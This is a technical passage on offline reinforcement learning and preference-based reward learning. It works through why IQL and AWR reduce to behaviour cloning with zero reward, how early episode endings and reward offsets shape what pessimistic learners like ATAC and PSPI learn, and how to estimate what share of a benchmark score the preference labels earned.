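On hopper-medium, IQL with a zero reward scored almost exactly what behaviour cloning did, as the policy update formulas for both IQL and AWR predict. With a constant nonzero reward, the same formulas can produce a hopper that stays upright, because the recordings stop when the robot falls.

### From zero reward to cloning

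Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced AWR in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* as two supervised learning steps:

1. A value network V learns to predict the return R that followed each recorded state.
2. A policy network π learns to reproduce the recorded actions, giving each one the weight exp((R − V)/β).

The advantage, R − V, is how much better things went than expected from that state. The temperature β is positive, and a small β concentrates the weight on the best actions. The policy maximises the average of weight × log π(a | s) over the dataset.

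Shin and colleagues consider the case where every reward is zero. Every return R is then 0, so the best prediction V and the advantage are also 0. Every recorded action therefore gets the weight exp(0) = 1, whatever the value of β. The objective becomes the average of log π(a | s), which is the same as in behaviour cloning.

Peng and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy gives the same answer. It multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by that action's weight, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Equal weights leave the probabilities unchanged, so if 70 per cent of the recorded actions at a junction are left turns, the learned policy also turns left 70 per cent of the time.

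IQL uses the same kind of policy step but estimates values differently. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) train Q(s, a) towards r + γV(next state), and V(s) towards an upper expectile of Q over the recorded actions. An expectile is an average that counts errors on one side more heavily. If two equally common actions have values 0 and 10, their ordinary average is 5 and their 0.9 expectile is 9. The policy step weights each recorded action by exp(β(Q − V)). Here β multiplies the advantage, Q − V, so a small β brings IQL close to cloning.

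With zero reward, Q is just 0.99 times the value of the next state. If the untrained networks' values lie between −M and M, any expectile of them does too, so each full round of fitting shrinks the range by one per cent. After 500 rounds, every value is within 0.007M of zero. The only stable solution is Q = V = 0, which again gives every action a weight of 1, so IQL's policy step also reduces to behaviour cloning.

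Real networks reach this solution only approximately. With β = 3, an error of 0.1 in Q − V changes an action's weight from 1 to 1.35. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the IQL policy with zero reward lasted about as long as the clone on hopper-medium (an average of 539 steps against 541) and hopper-medium-expert (535 against 542). On hopper-expert it lasted 608 steps against the clone's 998, so there the networks probably did not settle at zero, perhaps because of the deleted falls.

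The derivation does not cover ATAC and PSPI, which also evaluate actions that their own policy would choose.

### Which recordings a clone can use

Cloning is enough when nearly all the recordings show the task done well, as in the expert datasets. Small copying errors can still accumulate, because a robot that drifts off the recorded path reaches states it has no examples for.

A policy cloned from medium-quality data is about as mediocre as the recordings, so learning from the reward could improve on it. A policy cloned from random data acts randomly. Data from many tasks poses a different problem, because it may contain all the right movements without showing which ones the current task needs. In Maze2D, for instance, cloning doesn't teach the policy to head for the goal that the experimenter scores.

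The form of the policy can make this worse. Li and colleagues' IQL policy is a Gaussian, a single bell curve over actions. If half the recordings push the ball left at a junction and half push it right, the best-fitting bell curve is centred between the two, where the ball is pushed neither way. A useful reward would weight one group more heavily and move the centre towards it.

### What an early ending adds to a constant reward

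If every step has a reward of c instead of zero and episodes never end, every state is worth c/(1 − γ), or 100c at a discount of 0.99. Q and V are equal, so the advantage is zero and IQL still clones the data.

Nearly the same is true when all episodes have equal length. AWR can differ slightly if it simply adds up the recorded rewards, because a state recorded 100 steps before the time limit then has a lower return than the same state recorded early on. This tilts the imitation towards early steps but gives the learner no information about the task.

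Early endings do tell it something. With a reward of 1 per step, the discounted return over n remaining steps is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 9.6 for ten remaining steps, 63.4 for a hundred, and 100 for an endless episode. Suppose two recordings contain the same state, with the hopper leaning forward, but the hopper takes a different action in each. It falls ten steps later in the first and a hundred steps later in the second. The value of the state is the average of the two returns, 36.5, so the actions' advantages are −26.9 and +26.9. The table uses β = 20 and AWR's weights.

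| Reward on every step | Return, early fall | Return, late fall | Weight, early fall | Weight, late fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 0.26 | 3.84 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −9.6 | −63.4 | 3.84 | 0.26 |

With a constant reward of +1, the policy gives 94 per cent of its probability to the action that kept the robot up longer, and with −1 it gives 94 per cent to the action that led to the early fall. Shin and colleagues describe the weights as proportional to a trajectory's length for positive c and inversely proportional for negative c. They are right that the weights rise with length in the first case and fall in the second, but the weights depend exponentially on the discounted return.

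The effect depends on the value the learner assigns to the end of an episode. After a recorded fall, the learner adds no future reward, which is equivalent to a reward of zero on every later step. Falling is therefore worse than continuing if the constant reward is +1, and better if it is −1.

On the hopper, the +1 also equals the survival bonus in the true reward. The halfcheetah's reward has no such bonus and its episodes never end early, so a constant reward neither matches part of the true reward nor provides information about the task through early endings.

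When an episode ends because the robot has succeeded, a constant positive reward discourages success, since finishing early means collecting less reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning, isolates this effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that happens to give all states a negative reward does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version. *DERAIL* notes that imitation learning code commonly makes the mistake of assigning the end state a value of zero. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the end state's value to be exactly zero.

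### The offset that comparisons leave open

This matters for preference learning because the usual labels do not determine the reward's zero point. A constant b added to every step's reward cancels in the exponential Bradley–Terry formula.

If a reward model gives 0.6 to each step of steady hopping and 0.4 to each step of wobbling, a 25-step segment of hopping sums to 15 and one of wobbling sums to 10. The predicted probability that a person prefers the hopping is then 0.993. Subtracting 1 from every step's reward changes the sums to −10 and −15, but the difference is still 5, so the probability stays the same. No number of such labels could therefore distinguish the two versions of the reward.

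The offline learner, however, uses these rewards on whole episodes. For example, one recording might show 100 steps of hopping before a fall, and another ten steps of wobbling before a fall. Under the original rewards, their returns are 0.6 × 63.4 = 38.0 and 0.4 × 9.6 = 3.8, so hopping has the higher return. After the subtraction, the returns are −25.4 and −5.7, so the quick fall ranks higher. The ranking flips at an offset of about −0.64.

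If episodes never end, the offset adds 100b to every state's value, so it doesn't change any decisions. The problem arises only when episodes can end early, as in hopper, walker2d and AntMaze.

Comparisons between segments of different lengths would determine the offset b, because b would add 100b to the total reward of a 100-step segment and only 10b to that of a ten-step one. Standard practice compares segments of equal length, so the labels leave b undetermined. The model can still learn from the labels that the steps just before a fall are worse than other steps, but not how those steps compare with the zeros that follow the end of the recording.

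### How code sets the offset

Where the labels don't fix the reward's offset, the network design and preprocessing do. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the predicted rewards for the two segments' steps in opposite directions with equal strength, so if the network's last layer is linear, the gradient on its bias term, which adds the same number to every output, is exactly zero. The average reward therefore depends largely on the initial weights and on side effects of fitting the reward differences between segments.

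Many reward models also pass their output through tanh, which keeps each reward between −1 and 1. Choi and colleagues say this is done to put the members of an ensemble on the same scale. The bound limits the offset but doesn't determine its sign. LiRE's linear score is an exception because adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio of the sums, so the labels do affect the zero point. LiRE's rewards are always positive, so in a task where episodes can end early, continuing an episode always adds reward. This suits a hopper but not a robot that should finish quickly.

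For tasks that end on success, the remedy is to shift the reward below zero, as Li and colleagues did for Meta-World, so that finishing sooner gives a higher return. At their discount of 0.998, a robot that receives the full penalty of −1 at every step has a return of about −91 if it succeeds after 100 steps and −226 if it succeeds after 300.

A learned reward on AntMaze can run into the same problem. Suppose it gives 0.5 for each step on the way and 1 on arrival. Arriving after 100 steps returns 32.1, while wandering forever returns 50. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these to −31.7 and −50, so arriving becomes the better choice.

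With AntMaze's true reward, the same subtraction doesn't change the ranking but makes every difference 100 times as large. Arrival after 100 steps is worth 0.37 before the subtraction and −63.4 after it, while arrival after 300 steps is worth 0.05 before and −95.1 after.

The size of the differences matters because AWR and IQL exponentiate them. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on IQL's weights as multiplying β by ten. In the example of the two falls, with a reward of +1, an expectile of 0.7 and β = 3, the action that led to the late fall has an advantage of 16.2 and a weight of e⁴⁸·⁵. Peng and colleagues cap the weights in AWR to prevent such large values, but then all actions whose weights exceed the cap get the same weight.

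Rescaling the rewards before training, known as reward normalisation, avoids relying on the cap. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that leaving out normalisation cut IQL's total return by 17.2 per cent, the largest loss among five harmful changes to the implementation.

The name covers operations with different effects. Dividing by a positive number changes the sharpness of the weights but not the zero point. Subtracting the minimum or the mean moves the zero point. The table applies four conventions to the rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, assuming the dataset has equal numbers of hopping and wobbling steps. All four preserve the preference order in the labels, and each return is for a recording that ends in a fall.

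| Convention | Hopping step | Wobbling step | Wobbles for 10 steps | Wobbles for 100 steps | Hops for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 25.4 | 38.0 |
| Subtract 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −5.7 | −38.0 | −25.4 |
| Rescale to between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63.4 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 1 | −1 | −9.6 | −63.4 | 63.4 |

Steady hopping is best under three of the conventions. For a robot that can only wobble, staying up is better under the original output, staying up and falling at once are equally good under the rescaled reward, and falling at once is better under the other two. Rescaling and standardising give the same result whatever offset the network started with, but they replace an accidental zero point with one set by convention.

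Two reward models that fit the labels equally well can therefore produce different hopper scores just because their offsets differ. A good control for this on the hopper and walker2d is to replace every reward with the average learned reward, which keeps the offset and discards everything else learned from the labels. Shin and colleagues' average-reward runs do the same with the true reward. A run with zero reward does not control for the offset, because every return is then zero whether or not the episode ends early.

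## How pessimism and narrow data replace the reward

Cloning explains IQL's scores with a zero reward, but not those of ATAC and PSPI. Hoppers trained with ATAC and PSPI stayed up longer than those in the dataset, even when the reward penalised staying up. Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of two causes. Pessimism makes the learner favour policies that stay within the data support for a whole episode, a tendency they call the "survival instinct", and in many datasets the only policies that can do so are good at the task.

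### A grid with a key and lava

The simplest demonstration uses a five-by-five grid. The agent can step forward, turn left or turn right, and it has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is +1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. Once the agent reaches the key, it stays there without penalty.

The dataset has 500 recordings. In 100, the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it always takes the same route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, or after 19 steps if it has not reached the key, so only successful recordings last the full 20 steps.

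A clone that takes the most common action in each state follows the 400 recordings into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic learner for problems small enough to list every state in a table, gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones (zero, random and negated).

PEVI computes values backwards from the last step. To value an action, it averages the reward plus the next state's value over the action's n recordings, then subtracts a penalty of β/√n. An action with no recordings gets a floor value below any possible return. Recordings stop at the lava, so the state that follows has no recorded actions and gets the floor value. Recordings that reach the key continue to the end, where the value is 0.

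Suppose β is 1 and the agent enters the lava on its fifth step, with 15 steps remaining. The floor at that point is −31 for the true reward, −17 for the negated reward, and −16 for the other two. The penalties total about 0.25 on the lava route and at most 2 on the key route.

| Reward on the recordings | Value of the lava route | Value of the key route |
|---|---|---|
| True | −32 | −1 |
| Zero | −16 | −2 |
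| Random, between 0 and 1 | −11 at best | −2 at worst |
| Negated | −16 | −3 |

The negated reward gives +1 for touching lava, but this is tiny compared with the floor value. The information about the task comes from the rule for stopping the recordings. Li and colleagues say the data has a length bias when longer recordings are better.

With the constant rewards in the previous section, the learner valued the end of an episode at zero, so a reward of −1 per step made it better to fall early. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they deleted the recorded falls, so what follows the last remaining step is unknown and a pessimistic learner can give it a very low value. In their ATAC and PSPI runs, training targets could go as low as −200 for a reward of −1 per step. With that value at the end, a recording that stops after 10 steps is worth −9.6 − 0.904 × 200, or about −190, and one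 that stops after 100 steps is worth about −137. Staying up longer is now better, even though every step has a reward of −1.

### The constrained problem

To state this in general terms, let c(s, a) be a cost of 1 for any state and action outside the data support and 0 for anything inside it. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

maximise the expected return under the given reward, subject to an expected total cost c of at most 0.

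Since c is never negative, a policy satisfies the constraint only if it never leaves the data support. The given reward only helps choose among these policies, so it has little effect on the choice when there are few of them.

Cloning also keeps to recorded actions, but it does not solve this problem because it imitates one step at a time, and a recorded action can lead to a state where the recording stopped. In the grid, the data contains every step of the clone's route into the lava but no step that continues from there.

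### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues measure this with positive data bias. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for every reward in the set, every policy that solves the constrained problem for that reward to within a small error δ has a true return at most ε + O(δ) below the best possible, where O(δ) is a term that shrinks in proportion to δ. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite when ε = 0. The definition takes the worst case over rewards and policies, so one reward that favours a bad policy well covered by the data is enough to weaken the bias.

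They prove that several kinds of data have this property:

- Recordings of an optimal policy are infinitely biased for any reward, because the only way to stay within the data is to do what that policy does. A deterministic policy that is close to optimal gives a strong but finite bias.
- Length bias is enough when every full-length recording is nearly optimal. Short recordings can be arbitrarily bad, as they are in the grid.
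- Any dataset is biased for rewards that rank policies nearly as the true reward does.

Data from an expert that makes rare, serious mistakes does not produce this bias. If one recorded action in a hundred is terrible, that action is still in the data support, and a learner trained on a bad enough reward can choose it every time. A clone would copy the mistake only about one time in a hundred, so expert data can be good for cloning but still let a wrong reward mislead a pessimistic learner.

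The third kind matters for learned rewards. If the reward model matches the true reward to within an error e on every recorded step, apart from changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant offset in episodes that never end, the proof gives ε = 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, true rewards between 0 and 1, and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a maximum return of 100, and the model's predictions outside the data hardly matter. With e = 0.25, the bound is 50, which guarantees very little.

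### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem needs four conditions:

1. The data cover every state and action that the best policy visits.
2. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards that contains the given one.
3. The learner is sufficiently pessimistic.
4. The constrained problem is well behaved: relaxing the constraint slightly allows only slightly more of the given reward.

With high probability, the learned policy's true return is then within ε + O(ι) of the best, and its discounted probability of leaving the data support is at most ι. The error ι shrinks as the dataset grows and the learner becomes more pessimistic.

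The proof starts from the fact that the data contain no information about rewards outside the support. Many reward functions therefore agree with the given reward on every recorded step and differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues call a learner admissible if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every one of these reward functions. One of them is the given reward minus a large penalty λ for every step outside the data. Because an admissible learner's policy must do well under this reward, it rarely leaves the data and gives up little of the given reward. By a standard duality argument, such a policy nearly solves the constrained problem, and positive data bias then bounds its loss under the true reward.

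For episodes of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the proof uses a penalty of 2H + 1, which is 41 for the grid. Total rewards lie between −H and H, so one step outside the data lowers the total by more than any policy could gain from it. The argument assumes that a policy that ever leaves the data does so for at least one step on average, which holds when the environment is deterministic. If a risky recorded action leads out of the data once in a hundred tries, a penalty of 41 lowers the total reward by only 0.41 on average, and a learner would accept that for a gain of 1. The penalty needed therefore depends on the environment, and ruling out every such gamble in the grid would take a penalty of about 4,000.

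### Two corollaries and a safety test

Li and colleagues conclude from the theorem that offline learning is "doubly robust": given data that cover the best policy, a pessimistic learner does well if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. This helps preference learning tolerate errors in the reward model, but it also makes the reward model harder to evaluate, because on positively biased data a learner can score well whether its reward model is good or useless.

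The other conclusion is that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy will rarely visit an unsafe state, whatever the reward. The behaviour policy need not be safe. The recorded hoppers fell over, but deleting the falls leaves only steps in which they are still upright.

They tested the safety claim on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which a simulated point robot or car does a task and incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with three random seeds. They compared these runs with the best published result on each dataset from algorithms designed for safe offline learning, which train on the full data and receive a target for the total cost. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe. The table averages their individual results over four datasets per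 task.

| Task | ATAC reward | ATAC cost | PSPI reward | PSPI cost | Best specialised reward | Best specialised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Circle | 0.58 | 4.7 | 0.54 | 4.3 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Goal | 0.47 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Push | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 datasets, PSPI on six and the best specialised algorithm on seven. Li and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair outside the circle tasks, since ATAC and PSPI had less data and no cost target. They suggest that safe policies are hard to learn from the circle-task data, since the other algorithms struggled too, but the specialised algorithms incurred about a third as much cost on those tasks.

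The test is weaker than the corollary in two ways. First, a normalised cost of 1 corresponds to a total cost of about 34 per episode, so an agent that counts as "safe" in this benchmark can still behave unsafely many times, while the corollary describes a policy that almost never does. Second, the runs used the true reward, so how long the hopper and walker2d stay upright is better evidence that agents remain safe when the reward is wrong.

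### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Nobody can compute positive data bias exactly for a robot dataset, because the definition covers every reward in a set and every near-solution. Li and colleagues' estimate uses only three wrong rewards and the policies that one learner gets from them. If the best return is 100 and the lowest wrong-reward return is 80, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. The estimate rises steeply as the lowest return approaches the best, so a lowest return of 90 gives 10, and 99 gives 100.

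The definition describes only the data, but the estimate also depends on the learner. The table applies the formula to Li and colleagues' D4RL scores, with 100 as the best return.

| Dataset | Lowest wrong-reward score, ATAC | Estimate, ATAC | Lowest wrong-reward score, IQL | Estimate, IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 91.5 | 11.8 | 53.1 | 2.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 48.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
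| hopper-expert | 110.7 | infinite | 48.5 | 1.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 72.7 | 3.7 | 53.3 | 2.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 41.0 | 1.7 | 37.9 | 1.6 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.4 | 13.2 | 89.3 | 9.3 |

The estimated bias of the hopper-expert dataset is infinite with ATAC and almost zero with IQL. The estimate can be too low if the learner fails to stay within the data, and too high if the three rewards tested don't include the most harmful one. It is best read as describing one learner on one dataset.

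### Where the account fits

Li and colleagues prove admissibility for nine algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI and several that learn a model of the environment. The nine do not include CQL, Decision Transformer, AWR or IQL, and IQL is the learner in most of the preference studies described so far. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions and ignore the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, a simplification that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

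Episode length is a more direct test of this explanation than the score is. The averages below come from their results on the ten hopper and walker2d datasets, where an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 876 | 890 |
| PSPI | 816 | 864 |
| Decision Transformer | 732 | 748 |
| IQL | 526 | 495 |
| CQL | 249 | 457 |

The recorded episodes average 532 steps, and those of a policy cloned from them average 579. ATAC and PSPI, the two learners in the table with a proof, keep the robots up much longer than this, even with a reward that penalises staying up, but IQL does not. After the falls are deleted, IQL's target for the last remaining step includes the value of a state with no recorded action, and nothing in IQL's training pushes that value down. Decision Transformer is hard to explain on this account, since it has no pessimism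 but its episodes still last 200 steps longer than the recorded ones.

The tuning results also agree with the theory. In ATAC and PSPI, a smaller coefficient β (a different β from PEVI's) means more pessimism. On the ten hopper and walker2d datasets, the best β for ATAC was smaller with the negated reward than with the true one in eight and equal in two. For PSPI it was smaller in eight, equal in one and larger in one. Li and colleagues chose these settings with only two seeds, so individual values are unreliable, but the pattern is consistent with a misleading reward taking more pessimism to override. The right setting therefore depends on how wrong the reward is, which someone with only a learned reward does not know.

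### Wider data make the reward matter

Adding recordings enlarges the set of policies that can stay within the data. The best policy in this set can only improve if the reward is correct, but a wrong reward leaves the learner with more bad policies to choose from.

Suppose someone adds 100 recordings to the grid dataset, each showing the agent turning on the spot for the full 20-step episode. Turning now keeps the agent within the data as long as going to the key does, with about the same penalties. Under the true reward, going to the key earns 0.92 and turning earns −0.20, so the learner still goes to the key. Under zero reward, both earn the same. Under the negated reward, turning earns 0.20 and going to the key earns −0.92, so the learner turns on the spot.

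The robot datasets show the same effect. Wrong rewards hurt ATAC and PSPI most on the medium-replay data for the hopper and walker2d, which contain many ways of staying upright. On hopper-medium, by contrast, a recording's normalised score is almost proportional to its length. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt when no good reward is available, contrary to the usual advice to collect data that are as exploratory as possible. Someone testing a reward model, however, needs diverse data, since only data with several ways to survive can show whether the model tells them apart.

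### When the data oppose the user

The same mechanism can work against the person whose preferences the reward expresses. Li and colleagues warn that offline learners may reproduce social biases in the data, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabelling with a different reward may not easily correct them. They add that if a bias conflicts with the user's intention, even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. Their first corollary implies that this can happen only when the data don't cover the wanted behaviour or the learner falls short of the theory, both of which are common in practice.

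ATAC scored 91.5 on hopper-medium when trained with the negated reward, which penalises forward speed and staying up. This is a success if the aim is robustness to a wrong reward. But for a user who wanted the hopper to move backwards, the negated reward is closer to the right one, and ATAC still produced a hopper that runs forwards. Preference labels that favour unusual behaviour have the same problem on data like these.

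### Choosing data instead of rewards

Li and colleagues also suggest that if the data support can stand in for the reward, a designer can steer a learner with a poor reward by choosing what to record and when to stop. On the study's project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they point out that people already do this unintentionally. People collecting data have limited time, so they often reset a robot that is making no progress, and they intervene before it does damage. Both habits make the better recordings longer. The workshop version, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (2023), explicitly describes the data bias as a human one. On this view, a person's judgement can influence the policy through the decision to stop a recording as well as through a comparison of two clips.

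The approach would be most valuable where examples of failure are unethical to collect. In medicine, a learner should not need records of harmed patients to learn to avoid harm. There is still little evidence for deliberate steering. Apart from the grid, it comes mainly from deleting the falls and ending the Meta-World episodes on success, and both use knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues did not test image observations or learners that model the environment.

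Two later papers on preference learning use the wrong-reward test without taking up the theory. Choi and colleagues ran the same three wrong rewards on each of their datasets and treated a high score with any of them as a sign that the dataset is unsuitable for offline preference learning. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL on each task with the true reward and with zero reward and reports both scores. On most of its tasks, policies trained on learned rewards score between the two. IQL with zero reward is close to behavior cloning, so the lower score measures what imitation achieves and is little guide to what a more pessimistic learner could do without a reward.

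## How much of a published score the preference labels earned

A learner's scores with a zero reward and with the true reward usually bracket its score with a learned one. The position between them measures what the learned reward added:

share earned = (preference score − wrong-reward score) / (true-reward score − wrong-reward score).

A share of 0 means the learned reward did no better than a useless one, and a share of 1 means it did as well as the true reward. The three scores must come from the same learner, dataset and settings, because otherwise the ratio mixes the effects of the labels and the set-up.

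### Two similar scores with different meanings

Shin and colleagues published all three scores for AWR. Their preference scores use a scale on which a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100, but their zero-reward results are raw returns, so these need converting. On halfcheetah-medium the random policy returns −285.8, zero reward 3,898.3 and the true reward 4,096.0. Zero reward therefore scores

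100 × (3,898.3 + 285.8) / (4,096.0 + 285.8) = 95.5.

The reward learned from comparisons achieved a high score of 103.0, but the labels could account for only 4.5 of those points. The rest came from the recordings and the learner.

On Maze2D-medium, the learned reward scored 86.4, which looks worse than the halfcheetah score. Zero reward returns 34.5 on this task and a random policy returns 44.8, so zero reward scores −11.5 on the normalized scale, where the random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. The learned reward covered 97.9 of the 111.5 points between zero reward and the true reward, a share of 0.88. This is good evidence that the reward model captured the task, while the halfcheetah score provides almost none.

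The table repeats the calculation for eight of their datasets, using reward models trained on random pairs and on pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Share, random pairs | Share, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 10.0 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11.5 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| flow-merge-random | −72.5 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
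| halfcheetah-random | 80.0 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 0.80 | 1.69 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 93.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 95.5 | 102.2 | 103.0 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 88.6 | 111.4 | 91.0 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| hopper-medium | 83.4 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The shares on the mazes and on flow-merge are believable because training with zero reward fails there. Most of the other shares differ widely between two versions of the same method. On halfcheetah-random, the ensemble's share is 1.69, but it beats zero reward by only 0.8 points on the D4RL scale.

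In the same study, six people labeled pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement on the medium maze. Policies trained on their answers had an average return of 117.3, a share of 0.83. The shares for individual participants ranged from 0.80 to 0.87, so each person's labels supplied most of what the true reward supplies.

### When the ratio is undefined or unstable

The ratio is undefined when the true and wrong rewards score the same, as on Kitchen-complete, where both return 0.3 of a subtask. It is misleading when the wrong reward scores higher. On hopper-medium, giving every step the dataset's average reward scores 103.6 on the scale above, compared with 100 for the true reward. Ensemble disagreement, which scores 93.6, then gets a share of (93.6 − 103.6) / (100 − 103.6), or 2.8. Random pairs score only 90.4 but get a larger share, 3.7.

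A small positive gap is nearly as bad. If each of the three scores has an independent standard error e, the standard error of a share s is roughly

e × √(1 + s² + (1 − s)²) / (true-reward score − wrong-reward score).

Shin and colleagues averaged three seeds and gave no spread for these runs, so any value of e is a guess. If e is 5 points, the share is 0.88 ± 0.06 on Maze2D-medium and 1.67 ± 2.3 on halfcheetah-medium. Even if e were 15 points on Maze2D-medium, the uncertainty would be only 0.18. Estimating a share near 1 to within about 0.1 requires a gap about 14 times as large as e, which few locomotion datasets have.

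A share above 1 can reflect a real gain, because the true reward isn't always the best reward to learn from. On the Kitchen dataset that contains some full solutions, Rajaram and colleagues scored 64.8 with SARA's learned reward and 44.9 with the true one. Kitchen's true reward counts completed subtasks, and a learned reward that changes gradually along the way may be easier for an offline learner to use.

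Averaging shares across datasets lets the least informative dataset dominate, because dividing by a tiny gap produces the most extreme ratio. Averaging the scores first, then taking one ratio and reporting the gap beside it, is safer.

### Choosing the wrong reward

The subtraction removes whatever the control run shares with the preference run, so the choice of control decides what "earned" means.

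- Cloning removes what plain imitation of the recordings achieves, which for IQL is close to what a zero reward removes.
- A zero reward removes what the recordings and the offline learner achieve together.
- A constant equal to the average learned reward also removes the effect of the reward's offset.
- Shuffled labels remove everything except the answers. The experimenter keeps the same pairs of segments, reassigns the answers among them at random, and runs the rest of the pipeline unchanged, including the reward network, its tuning and the normalisation.

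Shuffling the labels is the most direct test of what they contributed, but it needs repeating. With ten questions, the budget in OPRIDE, random answers will agree with the real ones on eight or more about 5 per cent of the time, so a single lucky shuffle could make a good method look useless. A reward fitted to noise can also do harm, so a shuffled run may score well below a zero reward. A method that beats its shuffled version but not zero reward has learned something from the labels, even though it would have done at least as well without a reward model.

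### Preference Transformer's locomotion scores

Kim and colleagues reported that Preference Transformer almost matched the true reward on locomotion. Their main comparison has no wrong-reward run, so the table uses scores from Li and colleagues, who trained the same learner, IQL, on the same four datasets with a zero reward. The "simple model" is the feed-forward reward network.

| Dataset | Zero reward (borrowed) | Simple model | Preference Transformer | True reward | Share, simple model | Share, transformer |
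|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 16.5 | 11.6 | 84.5 | 83.1 | −0.07 | 1.02 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 52.8 | 57.8 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 15.5 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 73.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 106.2 | 108.3 | 110.1 | 107.8 | 1.37 | 2.54 |

The simple model matches the true reward on both walker2d datasets. On walker2d-medium-expert, a zero reward scores within two points of the true reward, so the result is not evidence about the quality of either reward model. On walker2d-medium-replay, a zero reward fails and cloning scores 19.3, so both learned rewards contributed to the scores there. Because they did equally well, the dataset supports learning from preferences in general but gives no reason to prefer a transformer.

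On hopper-medium-replay, Hejna and Sadigh's retuning raised the simple model's share from −0.07 to 0.81 without new labels. The share therefore depends on the reward model, its tuning and the learner as well as the labels, and a low share can mean that the reward model was a poor fit to good labels.

Averaging scores across the four datasets before taking the ratio gives a share of 0.98 for the transformer and 0.40 for the simple model. Averaging the four ratios instead gives 1.33 and 0.63. Nearly half of the transformer's total comes from walker2d-medium-expert, where the gap is 1.6 points.

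### Why borrowed controls are rough

These shares are approximate at best. The same learner with the same true reward gets quite different scores in different papers:

| Dataset | Kim and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Rajaram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 73.6 | 109.2 | 80.8 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 73.1 | 57.7 | 77.5 |
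| walker2d-medium-expert | 107.8 | 111.0 | 107.6 |

The share for Preference Transformer's score of 69.0 on hopper-medium-expert is 0.78 with the first paper's true-reward score in the denominator, 0.58 with the third's and 0.29 with the second's. Part of the variation is chance, since the standard deviation between runs on this dataset was 41 points in the first paper and 45 in the third. Another part comes from tuning. For the true reward on this dataset, Li and colleagues settled on a β of 0.3, which keeps the policy close to behavior cloning, while Kim and colleagues kept the settings of IQL's original implementation.

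The borrowed zero-reward scores also come from recordings with the falls removed, and on walker2d-medium-replay that removal alone ruins IQL's performance. Behavior cloning is a safer baseline for that dataset, and it leaves the shares at about 0.98. Neither control measures the effect of the learned reward's offset. A run with a constant positive reward and the falls kept would, but none of the three papers includes one in its main comparisons.

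For these reasons, a control borrowed from another paper can show that the choice of reward makes no difference on a dataset, but it can't support an estimate of the labels' share of a score to two decimal places. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an offline learner train it on wrong rewards as well as the true one. For preference learning, this adds one policy run per seed, and a zero reward needs no labels.

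### Controls in recent papers

Papers published since Choi and colleagues' wrong-reward checks vary in which datasets and controls they use:

- *Search-Based Credit Assignment* (2025) uses Choi and colleagues' Meta-World recordings and reports cloning of its expert demonstration.
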